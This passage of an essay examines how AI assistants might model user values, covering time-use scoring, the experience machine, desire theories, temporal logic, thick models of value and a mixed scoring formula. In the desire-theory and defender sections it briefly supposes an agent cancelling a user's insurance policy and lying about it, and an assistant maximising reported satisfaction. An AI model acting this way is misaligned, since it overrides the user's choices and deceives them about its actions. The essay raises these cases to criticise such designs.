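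A model can describe nearly all the value of home insurance that never pays out in terms of activities, as long as it looks beyond what actually happened. A diary of a year without a fire would record only ten minutes of paperwork and a $600 payment, but the model can also score the years in which the house might have burned down. If one house in 500 burns down each year, the policy is worth buying when a fire would leave the owner at least $300,000 worse off without insurance than with it. Most of that difference is in how the owner would live afterwards, such as working extra shifts or sharing a rented room.

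A right that someone never exercises is partly like insurance. A tenant's right to challenge an eviction is valuable when the landlord might attempt one, and it may also deter the landlord from trying. But someone who is certain they will never leave their country may still object strongly to a law that forbids leaving, even though they expect the law to make no difference to how they spend their time. Describing the right as a set of possible journeys leaves out their standing as a person who is free to go.

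### Why people refuse the experience machine

These cases rely on people objecting to changes they would never notice. The best-known test of such objections is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can give people any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, they forget that they plugged in. People must decide whether they would plug in for life or, in the original version, for two years at a time. Most refuse. According to the encyclopedia, 84% of participants did so in a study by Weijers and 71% in another by Hindriks and Douven.

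*The Experience Machine*, a passage from Nozick's 1974 book, argues that people would refuse a life of simulated experiences because they want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only for that reason. A model that summed feelings would recommend the machine, but an activity model could reject it, because someone floating in a tank isn't writing a poem.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine" that produces whatever effects a person would have had on the world. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* reports that he thought people would turn this down too, because they want to live their lives themselves. An agent that wrote the village history overnight would be a small result machine. The author might be glad to have a finished book or might feel robbed of the work, but a score based only on the outcome would be the same in both cases.

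Later experiments cast doubt on what the refusals show. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others prefer whatever they already have. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to this preference and to a dislike of risk. When researchers ask people to imagine they are already in a machine, fewer choose reality. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half their life in one, 55% chose the machine.

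In a version that avoids some of these problems, people compare two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is real. More than 90% of the participants in a study by Rowland said that a stranger should choose the real one. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, so the result is weak evidence.

Some people refuse to enter the experience machine because of their families. *Experience machine experiments* follows up a suggestion by Basil Smith that people may reasonably want to keep the relationships they have. Other participants mention duties to their children. Philosophers usually set such answers aside, because the thought experiment is supposed to be about a person's own good and Nozick tells readers to assume that nobody needs them to stay. But the builder of a preference model has no reason to discard them. Someone who would give up a lifetime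 of pleasure for their children's sake has a want that an assistant should know about, whether or not it is part of that person's own good.

### Desire theories

On a desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes better when the world is the way they want it to be, even if they don't know about it or spend any time on it. The theory easily accounts for all seven cases. The user wants the daughter provided for, the diaries unread and the real watch in the drawer, and each of these wants is either satisfied or not.

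The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a subjective version, in which people only have to believe they are getting what they want. On that version, the agent that cancelled the policy and lied about it did the user no harm. An assistant that maximized its user's reported satisfaction would be following the subjective version, probably without anyone having chosen it.

The standard desire theory has trouble with wants that seem to have little to do with the person's own life. Suppose the user reads a notice about a neighbour's lost cat, hopes someone finds it, and never thinks about it again. If the cat gets home, the theory implies that the user's life has gone slightly better, which is hard to believe. It also implies that the experience machine is good for the minority who want to plug in. So a complete list of someone's wants is probably longer than a list of what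 is good for them.

### What a defender can say

A defender of the activity framing can argue that outcomes matter because of the activities they make possible. Kauppinen's account of finished projects supports this argument, although Kauppinen is making a different one. A degree can show people better goals and equip them to pursue those goals, and a pianist who masters one piece can start on a harder one. On this view, a finished book is valuable for the talks, letters from readers and next book it leads to. That may well be most of its value to a young author, but it can't explain why finishing the book matters to an author who dies the same week.

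The defender could also count other people's hours, since the daughter's years at university consist of activities, and so does reading the village history. But those hours lie outside the user's week, so the user's time doesn't limit them and a calendar of that week can't show them. Counting them also doesn't account for the watch or the diaries.

Another reply is to describe activities more fully. Kauppinen discusses values that exist only while people keep up a practice, such as friendship or good government. A minister may be governing well while reading a report on health care in the bath. A time diary would record this as "bathing", but "governing well" is also a correct description. Leaving the diaries alone can likewise be described as part of being a loyal friend. This reply works, but it makes the value of each action depend on a commitment that may last decades, so a model can't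 score the hours separately and add them up. The model also needs facts that no record of times and places contains.

Finally, the defender can say that these wants aren't part of the person's good, much as Aristotle thought that events after death hardly affect how happy a life was. That may be right, but it defends only one of the three claims made for the activity framing. A model that ignored the daughter would still fail to predict that anyone would pay $40 a month for a policy that pays out only after they die. An agent that cancelled the policy because it did the user no good would serve the user very badly.

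### Storing more than hours

One alternative is to give an AI system preferences over extended courses of events, so that it scores a whole history instead of adding up scores for separate moments. Promises are easier to express this way, and so is the value of a life that makes sense as a story. For such values, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens when. The promise about the diaries could be written as

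$$\square\,(\text{promised} \rightarrow \square\,\neg\,\text{read})$$

The square means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "if so, then", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore means that if the user has made the promise, nobody reads the diaries from then on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest reward machines, which track what stage events have reached and give rewards accordingly. For a twelve-chapter book, the reward for each of the first eleven chapters could be only the enjoyment of writing it, and the reward for the twelfth could be the value of the finished book. Either method can also cover events after the user's death.

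But someone has to decide which stages and rules matter. A system that only stored comparisons between possible histories would need an enormous list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list would give little guidance in new situations. Rules can also be too narrow. The rule about the diaries doesn't cover the tapes in the same box, on which the friend recorded the same secrets.

The other alternative, "thick models of value", is meant to address that gap. Edelman and colleagues proposed these models in 2025 to constrain what can count as a value without choosing anyone's values, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence. They want the models to separate lasting values from impulses and social pressure, to represent values that people share, and to apply to new situations. Rankings of options lack the reasons needed for this. In their view, written principles such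 as "be helpful" do little better, because nothing in the text settles what helpfulness requires when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

In one such model, a value is what a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. "Attention" here means which features of the options the person looks at, not how much mental focus an activity takes. Klingefjord and colleagues, whose work Edelman and colleagues describe, had a language model interview people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Someone might begin with a slogan or a Bible verse, but on reflection, people turned out to be looking for things like a chance for her to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph.

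In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. That is encouraging for a method of settling disagreements, but it doesn't show that an agent guided by these values would make better choices for its user. Edelman and colleagues list that as an open question and say thick models are still mostly theoretical.

The table shows what each kind of model might store about the same user.

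| | Timed activities | Preferences over courses of events | What the user attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's diaries | Nothing | After the promise, nobody reads them | Whether they are keeping what a friend confided |
| The daughter | Hours spent together | She can finish university, even if the user dies | Whether she is free to choose her own life |
| The grandmother's watch | Two minutes a year | It stays in the family | Things that connect the family to its past |
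| The piano | Three hours a week | Those hours, and each piece learned in turn | Whether the playing is becoming more expressive |

An agent with the last column could work out that it should leave the tapes alone too, and that the grandmother's letters belong with the watch. But that column doesn't show whether the user has time to practise on Thursday, or how much of the piano budget should go on life insurance. This approach also excludes, by design, wants that are only means to something else, such as getting rich. Home insurance is mostly a means to an end, so an agent would have to store it elsewhere.

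### Scoring hours and outcomes together

These cases suggest a mixed model, which scores both how people spend their time and what becomes of the things they care about:

$$S = \sum_i v_i T_i + \sum_k w_k O_k$$

Here T_i is the hours spent on activity i, and v_i is the direct value of each of those hours. O_k is the probability that outcome k occurs, and w_k is that outcome's value to the person. The limits on money and time still apply. Life insurance raises the probability that the daughter finishes university without changing any T_i. DeSerpa's utility function already included both goods and hours, so the main change is to replace the goods with outcomes, including ones that nobody can buy. Adding the terms is a simplification, since the tenth hour of an activity is rarely worth as much as the first.

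The main danger is counting the same thing twice. Suppose a user expects to play a new piano for 300 hours, each worth $4 more than an ordinary free hour, for a total of $1,200. The designer also asks what owning a piano would be worth. The user thinks about playing it and says $1,200. The model adds the two figures, gets $2,400 and recommends a $2,000 piano, which leaves the user $800 worse off.

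The test from the seven cases can prevent this error. An outcome's value should include only what it would be worth if the person spent their hours the same way with or without it. This user would pay nothing for a piano they would never play, so the outcome is worth zero and the playing is worth $1,200. If the piano had belonged to the grandmother, it might be worth another $500 even with broken strings.

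Aristotle argued that happiness shouldn't count as one good among others, because if it did, adding even the smallest good to it would produce something better. Likewise, a designer who lists music, friends and the daughter's future, and then adds "a happy life", is probably counting the first three twice.

Double counting is harder to avoid when the outcome affects how the hours feel. An author might rate an hour of writing 5 out of 6 because the book is nearly finished, and rate the same work 2 after the publisher cancels it. Adding the value of the finished book to hours rated 5 counts some of that value twice. To separate the value of the book from the value of the hours, an agent would need ratings from days when the author doubted the book would be finished, and even those might be low because doubt is unpleasant.

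The same problem arises between people. Suppose music lessons are worth $300 to the daughter, and each of her two parents would also pay $300 for her to have them. An agent that served the whole household and added up everyone's scores would value the lessons at $900 and choose them over something worth $600 to the lodger, for whom nobody else in the house wants anything. The agent could avoid this by leaving out what people want for one another whenever it divides money or time among them. But then it would also ignore the promise about the diaries, since the friend is dead and has no score.
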